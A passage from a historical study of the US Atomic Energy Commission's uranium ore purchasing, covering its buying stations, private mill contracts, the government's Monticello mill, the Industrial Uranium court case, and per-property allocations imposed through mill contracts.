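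Their position lasted longer in vanadium than in uranium. The Colorado Metal Mining Fund Board's *Colorado Vanadium* (1961) reports that Colorado ores yielded more than 57 percent of the non-communist world's vanadium oxide in 1960. These three companies owned all four Colorado plants then producing it, at Uravan, Rifle, Durango and Grand Junction. The study warned that cuts in uranium buying could reduce vanadium output too.

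### Buying ore before there was a mill

In a new district, miners had little reason to dig ore that no nearby mill could treat, and a company could not get a mill contract without showing that it would have enough ore. The AEC dealt with this by buying the ore itself.

The AEC opened a buying station where it expected enough production to support a mill. A contractor weighed and sampled each load, and the AEC paid the miner, generally under its published price schedule. It then stockpiled the ore. When a company built a mill nearby, the AEC stopped buying there and sold its stockpile to the company.

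At Shiprock, New Mexico, on the Navajo Reservation, for example, the AEC opened a station in January 1952, which American Smelting and Refining operated. Kerr-McGee Oil Industries signed a mill contract in August 1953 and took over the station when it completed the mill in November 1954. Kerr-McGee later bought all 129,638 tons of ore that the AEC had accumulated at Shiprock, enough to run the mill for about 14 months at its initial capacity of 300 tons a day.

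Other stations had varying results.

| AEC buying station | Opened | Ore bought, tons | Mill that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marysvale, Utah | 1949–50 | 130,674 | None |
| Shiprock, New Mexico | January 1952 | 129,638 | Kerr-McGee, November 1954 |
| Edgemont, South Dakota | 1952–53 | 105,250 | Mines Development, July 1956 |
| Moab, Utah | 1953–54 | 687,685 | Uranium Reduction, October 1956 |
| White Canyon, Utah | October 1954 | 179,635 | Texas-Zinc, at Mexican Hat, November 1957 |
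| Riverton, Wyoming | March 1955 | 152,701 | Fremont Minerals, November 1958 |
| Globe, Arizona | 1955–56 | 23,885 | None |
| Tuba City, Arizona | February 1956 | 40,782 | Rare Metals, June 1956 |

In five of the six places where a mill followed a buying station, the AEC had started buying ore before it signed the mill contract. The exception was Tuba City, where Rare Metals already had a contract when the station opened and leased its new sampling plant to the AEC while it finished the rest of the mill. The AEC also had stations at Marysvale and Globe, but no company opened a mill at either place, so the AEC had to send that ore elsewhere.

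In some districts the AEC bought ore through the company that would later own the local mill. The Anaconda Copper Mining Company signed a contract in December 1951 for a mill at Bluewater, New Mexico, near limestone ores that prospectors had discovered the year before. Under separate contracts, Anaconda bought 320,726 tons of ore for the AEC. It later purchased 182,280 tons of that ore for its own mill, and the AEC sold the rest to other companies.

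The AEC's 1960 contract with the Petrotomics Company, in Wyoming's Shirley Basin, gave the company a market for its ore but let it decide whether to build a mill. Until April 1962, the AEC could direct the ore to other mills or have Petrotomics stockpile it. If Petrotomics stockpiled the ore, the AEC would advance 90 percent of the price. Petrotomics chose to build a mill, which opened in April 1962.

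Between 1949 and 1965 the AEC bought nearly 3.4 million tons of ore in these ways and sold almost three-quarters of it to private mills. The rest went to its own mill at Monticello. The purchases equaled only about 4 percent of the ore that mills treated under AEC contracts. They mattered mostly because they supported miners before a mill opened and gave the new mill ore to start on.

### The growth of the industry

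The number of mills grew slowly at first. The Vitro Corporation of America signed a contract in October 1951 and converted an alumina plant in Salt Lake City. Anaconda's mill followed in 1953 and Kerr-McGee's in 1954, bringing the number of private mills operating to eight. There were 11 by the end of 1956, and companies opened 13 in the next two years, including Union Carbide's replacement mill at Rifle. These counts exclude pilot plants and an Idaho plant that separated minerals without treating them chemically.

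Many of the newcomers were large companies from other industries. Kerr-McGee and Phillips Petroleum were oil companies, Anaconda was a copper producer, and the Homestake Mining Company, a gold producer, led two partnerships near Grants, New Mexico. One partnership included the investment firms J.H. Whitney and White, Weld as limited partners. Such companies could pay for much bigger mills than those of the late 1940s.

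They also needed the vanadium companies' expertise less, because much of the new ore held too little vanadium to be worth recovering and the AEC shared its own research on milling. At its pilot plant in Grand Junction, the AEC developed resin-in-pulp, a process in which resin beads collect dissolved uranium directly from the slurry of ground ore. At least seven private mills used some form of it.

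The largest discoveries were around Grants, where four mills with a combined capacity of 7,780 tons of ore a day opened in 1958. The mills at Uravan, Durango and Grand Junction and the new one at Rifle had a combined capacity of about 2,650 tons. Kerr-McGee's mill at Ambrosia Lake, north of Grants, could alone treat 3,630 tons a day.

When the AEC announced in October 1957 that it no longer wanted to expand production, it had signed contracts for most of the mills that opened in 1958. In April 1958 it made a limited exception for districts where miners had found ore but had no adequate market for it. The exception led to a few more contracts and to changes to existing ones.

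Under its Moab contract, the AEC could expand the market for ore without a new mill. *Mill Extension Will Bolster Economy*, a local newspaper report, describes an amendment that extended the contract to the end of 1966. The Uranium Reduction Company agreed to convert one of its acid circuits to a carbonate process because the district had ores rich in lime, which uses up acid. The AEC could also require the mill to treat more ore than the contract specified. The company's president, Mitchell Melich, said the agency was already doing this to provide markets for independent miners.

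Albrethsen and McGinley date this extension to 3 August 1956, but the year was probably 1959. The newspaper reports that negotiations began in February 1957, took two and a half years, and ended with a signing on a Monday. August 3 was a Monday in 1959 but a Friday in 1956.

The number of private mills peaked at 27 in 1961. By the end of March 1962, companies had built 28 mills in the western states, of which 23 were operating. Some had run short of good ore. The mill at Lakeview, Oregon, closed in November 1960 after two years, when the grade of its ore had fallen from about 0.20 percent to 0.09 percent.

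### Shares of the whole programme

The individual mill records add up to 347,696,642 pounds of U3O8, nearly all that the AEC bought from domestic sources. The table groups the mills by the company that ran them and divides Shiprock between its successive owners.

| Company | Mills | Pounds of U3O8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | Uravan, Rifle (two), Maybell, Gas Hills | 49,488,307 | 14.2% |
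| Kerr-McGee | Ambrosia Lake, Shiprock to 1963 | 47,848,192 | 13.8% |
| Homestake partnerships | Grants (two) | 42,252,424 | 12.2% |
| Anaconda | Bluewater | 39,649,637 | 11.4% |
| Atlas and its predecessor, Uranium Reduction | Moab | 38,500,282 | 11.1% |
| Vanadium Corporation and its successor, Foote Mineral | Naturita, Durango, White Canyon, Shiprock from 1963 | 13,655,821 | 3.9% |
| Climax | Grand Junction | 9,425,891 | 2.7% |
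| All others, including the AEC's Monticello mill | | 106,876,088 | 30.7% |

Five companies or partnerships therefore produced about 63 percent of the uranium, but none produced more than a seventh. The exact shares depend on how mergers and shared plants are counted. Homestake's share includes about 12 million pounds that its mill produced for United Nuclear, and would be 8.7 percent without them. Atlas's share would be 11.6 percent if the table included what it sold from the Mexican Hat mill after buying it in 1963. Vanadium Corporation's share would be 3.1 percent without Shiprock.

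Milling was more concentrated by location than by owner. The five mills around Grants, including Anaconda's at Bluewater, produced about 40 percent of the uranium in the table.

Of the early companies, only Union Carbide kept a large share. It replaced the Rifle mill, expanded Uravan, took over the Maybell mill in northwestern Colorado and opened another in Wyoming's Gas Hills. It also built two plants that concentrated ore before sending it to Rifle. Vanadium Corporation added little capacity after the late 1950s, and Climax stayed with its single mill.

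These totals give a poor picture of the early years, because the AEC bought so little then. It had made less than 0.7 percent of its eventual purchases by the end of June 1951, and less than 4 percent by the end of June 1955. When the AEC was shortest of uranium, it depended on two companies for almost all of its domestic supply. If Rifle had closed in 1948, the AEC would have lost half of that supply. By 1961 it could have lost any one company and still had most of its uranium.

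### Mergers and closures in the 1960s

Milling became somewhat more concentrated again after the AEC limited its purchases. Homestake-Sapin Partners took over the neighbouring Homestake mill in November 1961 and stopped feeding ore to it separately in April 1962. Atlas bought Uranium Reduction in 1962 and the owner of the Mexican Hat mill in 1963, then closed that mill in 1965. In March 1963 Vanadium Corporation bought the Shiprock mill from Kerr-McGee and shut the Durango mill.

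A company could close a mill and keep its AEC contract. United Nuclear bought Phillips Petroleum's mill and contract in February 1963. Within weeks it stopped feeding the mill and began sending its ore to Homestake-Sapin, in which it was a partner, but United Nuclear kept selling uranium under the Phillips contract until 1970. Susquehanna-Western also kept its contract after closing its Riverton mill in 1963, and paid another Wyoming mill to treat its ore. Because the mills had more capacity than the AEC's orders required, the right to sell to the government was probably worth more to these companies than the plants they closed.

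The number of sellers fell further as the last contracts ran out. Kerr-McGee made its final delivery to the AEC in December 1969 and the Homestake mill in June 1970, although both mills kept running for private customers. At most five companies were still delivering to the AEC in the second half of 1970.

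## Why did the government own the Monticello mill, and what did that add?

The AEC's only mill, at Monticello in southeastern Utah, produced 4,583,028 pounds of U3O8 between 1950 and 1960. That was about 1.3 percent of the domestic concentrate the AEC acquired over the whole programme, though the mill's share was about 7 percent for fiscal 1950 to 1956. The agency wanted private companies to do the milling and never bought a second mill to run itself, so it presumably wanted something from Monticello besides the uranium.

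### From vanadium mill to AEC mill

Vanadium Corporation of America chose the site late in 1940 as a depot for buying ore, hoping to encourage vanadium mining nearby. If there was too little ore to justify a new mill, the company could send it to its Naturita mill. In September 1941 federal officials overseeing defence production agreed to a mill at Monticello that could treat 120 tons a day. The Defense Plant Corporation, a government company that financed war factories, paid the $875,000 construction cost. Vanadium Corporation ran the mill and produced its first vanadium there in August 1942.

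The government kept ore buying separate from milling. In April 1942 the Metals Reserve Company opened a buying station at Monticello and appointed U.S. Vanadium, Vanadium Corporation's main rival, as its agent. Every producer, including Vanadium Corporation, then sold ore to the government, which had Vanadium Corporation or another company mill it. From January 1943 the Monticello mill also made a uranium sludge for the Manhattan District. The mill closed in February 1944, reopened in 1945 when Vanadium Corporation leased it, and closed again in 1946.

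The AEC bought the mill from the War Assets Administration, which sold surplus war property. Albrethsen and McGinley date the purchase to 28 July 1948, but the AEC had told Congress in February that it had "recently purchased" the plant. The two agencies may have agreed on the sale that winter and transferred title in July.

The AEC hired the Galigher Company of Salt Lake City to rebuild and run the mill. The work cost $1,191,000, more than the original mill, and gave the rebuilt mill a capacity of 100 tons a day. The first uranium delivery followed in January 1950. A local newspaper article, *AEC Uranium Plant in Monticello Employs New Refining Principle*, reports that the mill employed about 80 people and had by far the largest payroll in the county. The public could tour the plant before its trial run, but the AEC kept its methods and the amount of ore it treated secret.

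### Paying an operator for its costs

At Monticello the AEC owned the mill, the ore and the concentrate from the start, so it had no price to negotiate. It supplied the ore, reimbursed the operator's costs of running the plant, and paid a management fee. The two sides agreed on the fee in advance, so the operator did not earn more by spending more. The Manhattan District had used the same type of contract, called cost-plus-fixed-fee, for its own sludge plants.

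The main difference is that a cost-plus contract puts the risk on the AEC instead of the company. The hypothetical mill used earlier to illustrate the price formula had an estimated milling cost of $7.50 per ton of ore and an expected profit of $2.50. If milling cost $10.00, a company selling at a fixed price would make nothing. Under a cost-plus contract, the AEC would pay the extra $2.50, about 52 cents per pound of U3O8, and the operator would still receive its full fee. If the mill recovered more uranium than estimated, a company selling at a fixed price would keep the extra revenue, while under a cost-plus contract the AEC would get the additional uranium and the operator would get nothing more.

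Such a contract gives an operator little financial reason to economise. But it also removes the main reason to refuse difficult ore or an untested process, both common at Monticello, because the AEC pays if either works badly.

Besides running the machinery, Galigher managed the government's housing for workers, studied whether ores would suit the plant, and redesigned the process when they did not. The AEC approved its plans. Another contractor, American Smelting and Refining, bought, weighed and sampled the ore, so Galigher had no part in deciding what miners were paid.

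In 1956 Galigher declined to renew its contract because it wanted more time for its other business, according to *National Lead Discuss Contract at Monticello Mill*, a local newspaper report. The National Lead Company took over on 1 April under a letter agreement and signed a full contract a year later. National Lead ran the mill until it closed in January 1960.

### Testing new processes

Of the AEC's possible motives for buying the Monticello mill, process development is the best documented. In February 1948, the AEC told Congress that it preferred private production but thought it "desirable" to do some work itself to find the most efficient ways of extracting uranium from ore. It announced the purchase in the next sentence.

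The rebuilt plant first used a modified form of the salt roast used by vanadium mills. Workers dropped the hot roasted ore into sodium carbonate solution, ground it, and stirred it at 200°F to dissolve both metals. On suitable ore, this extracted 93 percent of the uranium and 85 percent of the vanadium. The local newspaper reported that the U.S. Bureau of Mines had helped develop the process and that no other plant used it.

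The most important trial began in November 1955, when Monticello opened the first full-scale plant to use the resin-in-pulp process. The new plant could treat 400 tons of ore a day. At the same time, the AEC removed the salt roast and vanadium recovery from the older plant and increased its capacity to about 200 tons a day.

Researchers had developed resin-in-pulp at the AEC's pilot plant in Grand Junction, which was far smaller than the Monticello mill. Albrethsen and McGinley report that the pilot plant operated from March 1953 to June 1958 and tested about 30,000 tons of ore from 40 mines across the West. The AEC dated its continuous operation from 1955, so it probably ran intermittently before then. National Lead ran the Monticello mill and, for at least part of this time, the pilot plant.

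Private companies soon adopted resin-in-pulp, but the pilot plant may have influenced them more than Monticello did. Rare Metals opened a resin-in-pulp mill at Tuba City in June 1956, and Uranium Reduction opened one at Moab that October. Both companies had signed their AEC contracts in the summer of 1955, before the Monticello plant was running. Monticello's results could have helped with design details and start-up problems, but they came too late to influence the companies' decisions to build.

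Monticello was more clearly ahead in treating high-lime ores. In August 1958 it switched from acid to an alkaline solution, used pressure vessels to dissolve the uranium, and kept the resin-in-pulp stage. The Moab mill converted to an alkaline resin-in-pulp process in 1961. When Rare Metals and its successor needed to treat high-lime Grand Canyon ore at Tuba City, they bought used equipment from the dismantled Monticello mill.

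The AEC could also try out health measures at Monticello. In 1958 it planned to study whether the mill met its licensing division's standards for uranium mills. It hoped to use the results to develop survey methods and remedies for private mills.

The AEC did not need to own a mill to run experiments, however. It bought concentrate from Vanadium Corporation's small pilot plant at White Canyon, and later from one at Canon City, Colorado, where the Cotter Corporation was working out how to treat Front Range ores. Nobody could predict Cotter's costs, so the AEC paid it $8 a pound. Monticello was a larger plant, and the AEC could rebuild it whenever it wanted without renegotiating a price.

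### Checking the private mills' costs

When the AEC negotiated with a mill company, the company usually knew more about the cost of milling. Owning a mill could help the AEC learn more about those costs. The companies' contracts required them to send the AEC regular operating data, but at Monticello the AEC also paid the bills, so it could see the costs directly.

There is some evidence that the AEC used this information. In a 1960s lawsuit, a trial commissioner of the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, found that Monticello had helped the AEC gather cost data useful in negotiations with private mills. The AEC described the Grand Junction pilot plant in similar terms in 1958. But it is an inference that the AEC bought the Monticello mill partly to check the companies' figures, because the finding concerns how the mill turned out to be useful, and the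 AEC did not mention cost data in its 1948 explanation to Congress.

It is less likely that the AEC could have used the mill as a threat. In 1950 Monticello could treat 100 tons of ore a day, compared with about 500 at Uravan alone. If either of the two vanadium companies had refused the AEC's terms, Monticello could not have replaced that company's output.

The mill was also an imperfect guide to what private milling should cost, because its process and ore kept changing. It recovered 78 percent of the uranium in its ore under Galigher and 85 percent under National Lead. Over the terms of their contracts, the private mill at Tuba City recovered 90 percent and the one at Moab recovered 96 percent.

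### Was public milling more expensive?

Uranium from Monticello cost the AEC an average of $9.92 a pound. In fiscal 1950 to 1960, the average for all mills was $9.70, or $9.69 without Monticello. The difference is small, and adjusting for timing reverses it.

| Period | Monticello, average cost per pound | Private mills, average price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Galigher, to March 1956 (private mills: fiscal 1950–56) | $11.16 | $11.70 |
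| National Lead, from April 1956 (private mills: fiscal 1957–60) | $9.36 | $9.27 |
| Whole period | $9.92 | $9.69 |

The private averages come from subtracting Monticello from the AEC's yearly totals, and the periods differ by three months. Monticello was cheaper than the private mills in the first period and slightly more expensive in the second. It looks worse over both periods combined because it made 31 percent of its uranium under Galigher, when costs were high everywhere, while the private mills produced most of theirs later. If the AEC had bought the same quantities at the private average in each period, it would have paid about $10.03 a pound, 11 cents more than Monticello's uranium cost.

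Monticello's yearly average cost ranged from $9.11 to $33.80 a pound. The highest figure is probably from fiscal 1950, when the mill delivered uranium only in the second half of the year and had few pounds over which to spread its costs. A new private mill would have the same problem, but the company would normally bear the extra cost.

Vitro's mill in Salt Lake City may be the best private comparison. Like Monticello, it began at about 100 tons a day, took most of its ore from southeastern Utah, and depended almost entirely on independent miners and AEC stockpiles. The AEC paid Vitro an average of $14.30 a pound under its first contract (1951 to 1956) and $10.23 under its second, which ran to early 1962. Both averages are well above Monticello's for roughly the same years.

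Part of that gap may come from comparing Monticello's cost with Vitro's price, which had to repay the company's investment within a few years and leave a profit. Albrethsen and McGinley do not break down the Monticello figure, so it may leave out what the AEC spent on the plant. The $1,191,000 rebuilding alone would add 26 cents a pound if spread over everything the mill produced, and the 1955 resin-in-pulp plant and the purchase of the mill would add more. As a government mill, Monticello also paid no income tax.

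Vanadium complicates the comparison further. The AEC credited Galigher's operation with the same 98.475 cents per pound of vanadium oxide that it guaranteed to private producers. The mill delivered 2,341,869 pounds, worth about $2.3 million, or $1.60 per pound of uranium oxide Galigher produced. The accountants probably subtracted this credit from the cost of the uranium, which would explain about half of the gap with Vitro's first contract, since Vitro recovered no vanadium.

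Other differences made Monticello look more expensive. It treated ores that other mills refused, paid for repeated changes of process, and recovered less uranium from each ton. On balance, the figures give no sign that public operation was wasteful, but they do not show that it was cheaper.

None of the figures includes the eventual cleanup. Monticello residents used tailings as fill and in concrete, and wind and water carried more off the site. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Monticello, Utah, Disposal and Processing Sites* (2025) reports that cleanup crews had removed about 150,000 cubic yards of contaminated material and restored 424 properties in and around the city by June 1999. Congress also authorised federal cleanup at many abandoned private mills, so public ownership was not the only reason the government paid for cleanup.

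### A market for ore that other mills refused

The Monticello buying station opened in August 1948, well before the mill was ready, and stayed open until 31 March 1962, more than two years after the mill closed. It bought 1,067,864 tons of ore, almost a third of all the ore the AEC bought. Most of the ore the mill treated came from small independent mines and from land the AEC had explored and then leased to miners.

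Monticello was also where the AEC's published ore prices applied directly. Circular 5 let any miner deliver up to 1,000 tons a year there without a contract, as long as the ore met its specifications, which included a limit of 6 percent lime. From July 1949 the AEC also offered to negotiate contracts for ore with too much lime. Its standard terms in 1956 gave the miner the higher of the Circular 5 price minus a lime penalty and the price with no payment for vanadium.

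Albrethsen and McGinley write that the station gave a market to independent producers whose ore no private mill in the area could treat. They do not give a separate tonnage for this ore, but the mill's technical history supports their claim. Much of its early feed was asphalt-like ore from Temple Mountain, Utah, which contained little vanadium and did not suit the salt roast. Workers had to roast it at a lower temperature, and even then extracted only 80 to 85 percent of the uranium. The mill later switched to an alkaline process because it was receiving high-lime ore.

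Private companies gradually took over these markets. In March 1958 Union Carbide opened a plant at Green River, Utah, that concentrated Temple Mountain ore for shipment to its Rifle mill. By the time Monticello closed in 1960, large private mills were operating at Moab and Mexican Hat. The AEC probably had less need by then for a mill that could take unusual ore, and it had already decided it did not want more uranium.

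Public ownership seems to have mattered more for buying difficult ore than for the other two possible purposes. A private company could test a process or report its costs under contract, but a price contract would have been harder to write for a mill that had to accept ores nobody yet knew how to treat.

### The Industrial Uranium case

The AEC did not promise to keep buying a miner's ore once a private mill could take it. The Industrial Uranium Company, which mined on the Navajo Reservation in Monument Valley, Arizona, began selling ore to the Monticello station in April 1956. Some shipments had too much lime. The first contract was for 3,000 tons, and the AEC later raised the limit to 16,000 for the year.

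In January 1957 the AEC offered Industrial Uranium a last contract, for deliveries up to 28 February. The Texas-Zinc Minerals Corporation was about to start buying ore for a new mill at Mexican Hat, about 30 miles from the mines, and Industrial Uranium began selling there instead, as the AEC had suggested. Texas-Zinc paid for the vanadium in the ore, as Circular 5 required, although its mill recovered none. To cover this expense, the AEC included 22.5 cents for vanadium in the price of each pound of concentrate, most of which was for payments to independent miners.

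When the Texas-Zinc mill shut temporarily in April 1958, Monticello took another 9,000 tons of Industrial Uranium's ore, so the public station was still useful as a backup. But that summer the AEC renegotiated Texas-Zinc's contract and cut the vanadium allowance to 2.5 cents, which it kept to cover a royalty owed to the Navajo. Texas-Zinc stopped paying miners for vanadium on 1 August.

Industrial Uranium asked to go back to Monticello, but the AEC refused. In June it had told the company that the station would close at the end of the month, though the station stayed open for almost four more years. The AEC also turned down a proposal to build another mill, and in January 1960 it refused to let the company sell extra ore to the Shiprock mill, which was willing to pay for vanadium. Industrial Uranium kept selling to Texas-Zinc and sued the government for the missing payments.

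The Court of Claims treated Circular 5 as a binding offer, which the AEC could not withdraw from miners who delivered qualifying ore. The government argued that the guarantee covered only ore delivered to Monticello, but the court answered that the AEC itself had sent the company to the private mills. The government also pointed to the 1,000-ton limit on deliveries without a contract. The court read this limit as a way to keep larger deliveries orderly, not as a cap on how much ore the guarantee covered.

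The court held that the AEC had never waived the 6 percent lime limit, so Industrial Uranium could recover vanadium payments only for shipments that met it. One judge dissented, arguing that the guarantee should not extend to individual low-lime shipments from a large producer that had never contracted to deliver only low-lime ore. In August 1967 the court entered judgment for $645,000.

The guarantee still applied when the ore went to a private mill instead of the public station, but Industrial Uranium had to wait years to collect. In the meantime it had to accept the private mill's terms, because the AEC controlled both its access to Monticello and whether it could sell elsewhere.

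## How did the AEC govern the miners through the mills?

By the late 1950s, miners sold nearly all their ore to private mill companies instead of to the AEC. Private buying stations bought more than 98 percent of the ore between July and September 1958. The AEC had no sales contract with most of these miners, but it still influenced what they earned and how much they could sell by writing conditions about their ore into its contracts with the mills.

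Most mines were small, so dealing with each one separately would have been a lot of work for little uranium. In the mid-1960s, Colorado and Utah had about half of the country's uranium mines but less than 8 percent of its uranium miners, according to the findings in *Begay v. United States* (1984), a federal district court decision in Arizona on a lawsuit by Navajo miners and their families. New Mexico had about 5 percent of the mines and half of the miners.

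The AEC helped miners directly before they had ore to sell. It tested samples for free, published geological surveys and paid bonuses for early production. It also improved more than 1,200 miles of roads and granted 49 leases on land where its own drilling had found ore. But once a miner had ore, a mill was usually the only buyer within reach.

### Passing the price on

Until 31 March 1962, the AEC's contracts required mills to pay independent producers at least the Circular 5 prices, premiums and allowances. The price the AEC paid for concentrate included the cost of ore at those rates, so without this requirement a mill could have collected that money and paid its miners less. Ore with 0.30 percent U3O8, for example, was worth $25.50 a ton under the schedule, before haulage. A mill that paid $20.00 would have kept the other $5.50, more than twice the profit of $2.50 a ton assumed in the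 earlier example.

For most miners, this clause mattered more than the circular itself. Scott and Heppenstall point out that by 1958 the Colorado Plateau ores formally covered by the circular made up only a small percentage of the uranium ore mined in the country. Miners elsewhere received Circular 5 prices mainly because a mill had agreed with the AEC to pay those prices.

The AEC could also change a miner's income by renegotiating its contract with the mill, to which the miner was not a party. In 1958, for example, the AEC cut the vanadium allowance in the price it paid Texas-Zinc, and the mill stopped paying Industrial Uranium for vanadium.

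### Making the mills buy

The contracts generally required a mill company to buy independent ore, if producers offered it, up to a stated percentage of the mill's needs, because a minimum price did not help a miner if the mill refused the ore. Dawn's contract reserved 100 tons a day for independent ore, a quarter of the mill's 400-ton capacity. The company could fill any unused part of that share with its own ore and refuse independent ore beyond it.

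Albrethsen and McGinley record the share of each mill's ore that came from outside the company. The table shows that share multiplied by the tonnage each mill treated under its AEC contracts.

| Mill | Share of ore from outside the company | Approximate tons |
|---|---|---|
| Canon City, Colorado (Cotter) | 92%, including AEC ore | 290,000 |
| Tuba City, Arizona (Rare Metals, later El Paso) | 78%, plus 8% from the AEC | 680,000 |
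| Naturita (Vanadium Corporation) | 49%, including ore from AEC leases | 290,000 |
| Durango (Vanadium Corporation) | 47% | 750,000 |
| Rifle, old and new mills (Union Carbide) | 38% | 950,000 |
| Grand Junction (Climax) | About a third, including AEC ore | 610,000 |
| Uravan (Union Carbide) | 26% | 1,490,000 |
| Gunnison, Colorado (Gunnison Mining) | 6% | 30,000 |
| Maybell, Colorado (Trace Elements, later Union Carbide) | 5% | 90,000 |

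Among the older vanadium companies' mills, Uravan got the smallest share of its ore from independent suppliers, but it bought the most independent ore because it was so much larger. About a third of the ore at Naturita, Durango, Rifle, Grand Junction and Uravan came from outside the companies.

These figures show what the mills bought, which could be more or less than their contracts required. The differences probably depend at least as much on who owned the nearby ore as on the AEC's terms. Maybell treated ore from the company's own open pits beside the mill. Tuba City came to rely on one outside mine, the Orphan Lode in Grand Canyon National Park. The term "independent" covered any miner who did not own a mill, so independent producers were not always small.

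The purchase clause probably mattered most where a company had enough ore of its own to fill its mill, because every ton it bought from an independent producer displaced a ton of its own. A mill that was short of ore would have bought from independents anyway.

### Sending ore to a mill

Some contracts let the AEC go further and direct ore from independent miners to a particular mill. The AEC bought concentrate only up to a yearly maximum, so the directed ore could have displaced the company's own. The contracts therefore raised the AEC's purchase obligation to cover the concentrate made from the directed ore. If a mill had a maximum of 400,000 pounds and the AEC sent it ore that would yield 20,000 pounds, the AEC would have to buy up to 420,000 pounds.

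The AEC could also require a mill to take ore that the agency had bought. Cotter's contract for its Canon City mill required the company to accept a considerable amount of ore from Wyoming's Shirley Basin, where the AEC was buying ore before the local mill opened. The AEC supplied about 23 percent of all the ore Cotter purchased, or nearly 70,000 tons.

In 1958 the AEC found that some districts had enough milling capacity for all their known ore, but that too little of that capacity was open to independent producers. The independents' reserves had grown since the AEC and the mills agreed on the original percentages. The AEC offered the milling companies longer contracts if they would mine their own ore more slowly and treat more independent ore in the meantime.

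Texas-Zinc accepted such a deal in August 1958, in the same round of negotiations in which Industrial Uranium lost its vanadium payments. The AEC extended the company's contract from March 1962 to the end of 1966. In return, Texas-Zinc agreed to process more ore from independent miners, to postpone delivery of about 1.5 million pounds of U3O8 until after March 1962, and to buy the AEC's stockpile at White Canyon. The deal gave independent miners more milling capacity without the AEC having to pay for a new mill or order anyone to stop mining.

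### Contracts instead of regulations

Governing by contract let the AEC set different terms in different places without issuing a public rule for each. Some producers objected. In January 1958, Gordon Weller of the Uranium Institute of America, which represented ore producers, wrote to the *Michigan Law Review* about the AEC's practice of negotiating individual ore contracts in areas that Circular 5 did not cover. The institute was studying whether this broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which barred federal agencies from making people follow unpublished procedures.

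Scott and Heppenstall thought the practice was lawful. They argued that the Act protected people against the enforcement of unpublished rules, whereas miners entered into these contracts voluntarily. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but the miners' choice was limited. When Scott and Heppenstall wrote, nobody could yet sell uranium privately, so a miner who rejected the AEC's terms had no other lawful market.

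Their argument concerned ore that the AEC bought directly. It would presumably apply even more easily to conditions in the mill contracts, because the companies bound by those conditions had negotiated and signed the contracts. The conditions affected the miners but did not formally require anything of them.

### A quota for every property

From April 1962, mills no longer had to pay independent producers the scheduled prices, but the AEC began to control which mines supplied them. Under limits the AEC had announced in November 1958, the government would buy uranium from each eligible property only up to a set quantity, called the property's allocation.

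The AEC normally based the allocation on the reserves that the owner had developed before 24 November 1958. That method did not work in areas with small, irregular deposits, where miners usually found the ore as they dug, so the AEC based allocations there on production between July 1956 and June 1960.

Owners requested allocations for more than 2,500 properties, and the AEC issued 800. Many of the others turned out to have no developed reserves. The AEC did not reject a property merely because mining it looked unprofitable. Albrethsen and McGinley write that it chose not to substitute its own judgement for the owner's. This policy cost the AEC little, because it paid only for uranium that a mill delivered, and if nobody mined a property, its allocation went unused.

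The AEC enforced the allocations through the mill contracts. Each contract listed every mining property that the mill company controlled and the number of pounds the AEC would buy from it. To use independent ore, the company had to sign a purchase agreement that named the property and set a maximum quantity, and the AEC had to approve it. The AEC and the company also agreed on a recovery factor, the share of the uranium in the ore that the mill would turn into concentrate. The most the AEC had to buy was therefore:

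**maximum purchase = (pounds allocated to the company's own properties + pounds allocated to properties under approved agreements) × recovery factor**

The company could not use ore from one property to fill another's allocation. If a property produced less than its allocation, the AEC's maximum purchase fell accordingly.

The AEC set allocations by property, which kept companies from filling their government sales with whatever ore was cheapest. A single quota for each mill would have been much simpler to run, but a company could have dropped its independent suppliers and used its own mines, or switched to a rich deposit discovered after the 1958 cutoff. Allocations by property also spared the AEC from monitoring output at hundreds of mines, because it could check a few dozen contracts and refuse to pay for concentrate that a mill could not trace to an allocation.

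### One mine's allocation

Juniper is a hypothetical independent mine with an annual allocation of 10,000 pounds of U3O8 in ore. Its ore contains 0.25 percent U3O8, or 5 pounds per ton, so it can fill the allocation with 2,000 tons.

The nearest mill controls properties with allocations totalling 500,000 pounds a year and has an agreed recovery factor of 90 percent, so it can sell the AEC up to 450,000 pounds of U3O8 in concentrate. After the mill and Juniper sign a purchase agreement and the AEC approves it, the mill's maximum rises by 90 percent of Juniper's 10,000 pounds, to 459,000.

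The table shows what happens at different levels of output from Juniper.

| U3O8 in Juniper's ore, pounds | U3O8 the mill recovers, pounds | AEC buys, pounds | AEC pays at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5,400 | 5,400 | $43,200 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | $72,000 |
| 13,000 | 11,700 | 9,000 | $72,000 |

If Juniper floods and produces only 6,000 pounds, the mill loses $28,800 in sales to the AEC. It cannot make up the difference from its own mines or from Juniper's neighbours, even if they have ore ready to ship. Under the older contracts, it could have replaced the missing ore with any other suitable ore, as long as it stayed within its yearly maximum.

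If Juniper produced 13,000 pounds, the mill would have 2,700 pounds of concentrate that the AEC had not agreed to buy. The company could sell it to another licensed buyer without asking the AEC, but no private sales took place until 1966. Before then, the mill would have had little reason to buy the extra ore unless it was willing to hold the concentrate. The allocation limited only government purchases, but in practice it also limited production at a mine like Juniper.

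The recovery factor could leave the mill with unsold uranium too. If the mill recovered 95 percent of Juniper's 10,000 pounds, it would have 9,500 pounds to sell, but the AEC would have committed to buy only 9,000. Before 1962, a mill that exceeded its estimated recovery could sell the extra uranium to the AEC, up to the limit for the whole plant.

If the mill still paid the old Circular 5 price of $20.75 a ton, Juniper would earn only $41,500 a year before any haulage allowance. That would have to cover wages, equipment, explosives, timber and any royalty to the landowner. The mine could not spread these costs over more ore, because the mill would not buy more than 2,000 tons a year.

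### Relief for small mines

Soon after the system took effect, the AEC reviewed the small independent properties and found that many could not operate economically at the output their allocations allowed. In June 1962 it announced relief for about 600 of them. Mills could now buy ore containing up to 20,000 pounds of U3O8 a year from each eligible property, as long as purchases from the whole group stayed within 1 million pounds a year.

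For Juniper, this could double permitted output to 4,000 tons and raise its income to $83,000. But under the group limit, only 50 of the 600 properties could have produced the full 20,000 pounds. If all 600 had shared the limit equally, each could have sold only 1,667 pounds, the amount in about 333 tons of ore like Juniper's. The relief could work only if many owners produced little or nothing.

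It was also a small concession for the AEC. At 90 percent recovery, the group's maximum would yield 900,000 pounds of concentrate a year, less than 3 percent of what the AEC had bought in fiscal 1961. Like the rest of the system, the relief worked through the mills, since the owner of a small mine still needed a mill contract that the AEC approved.

The AEC kept the allocations in force until the end of 1968. For its last two years of purchases, companies in the stretch-out programme could use ore from any domestic source.

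### What the contracts left out

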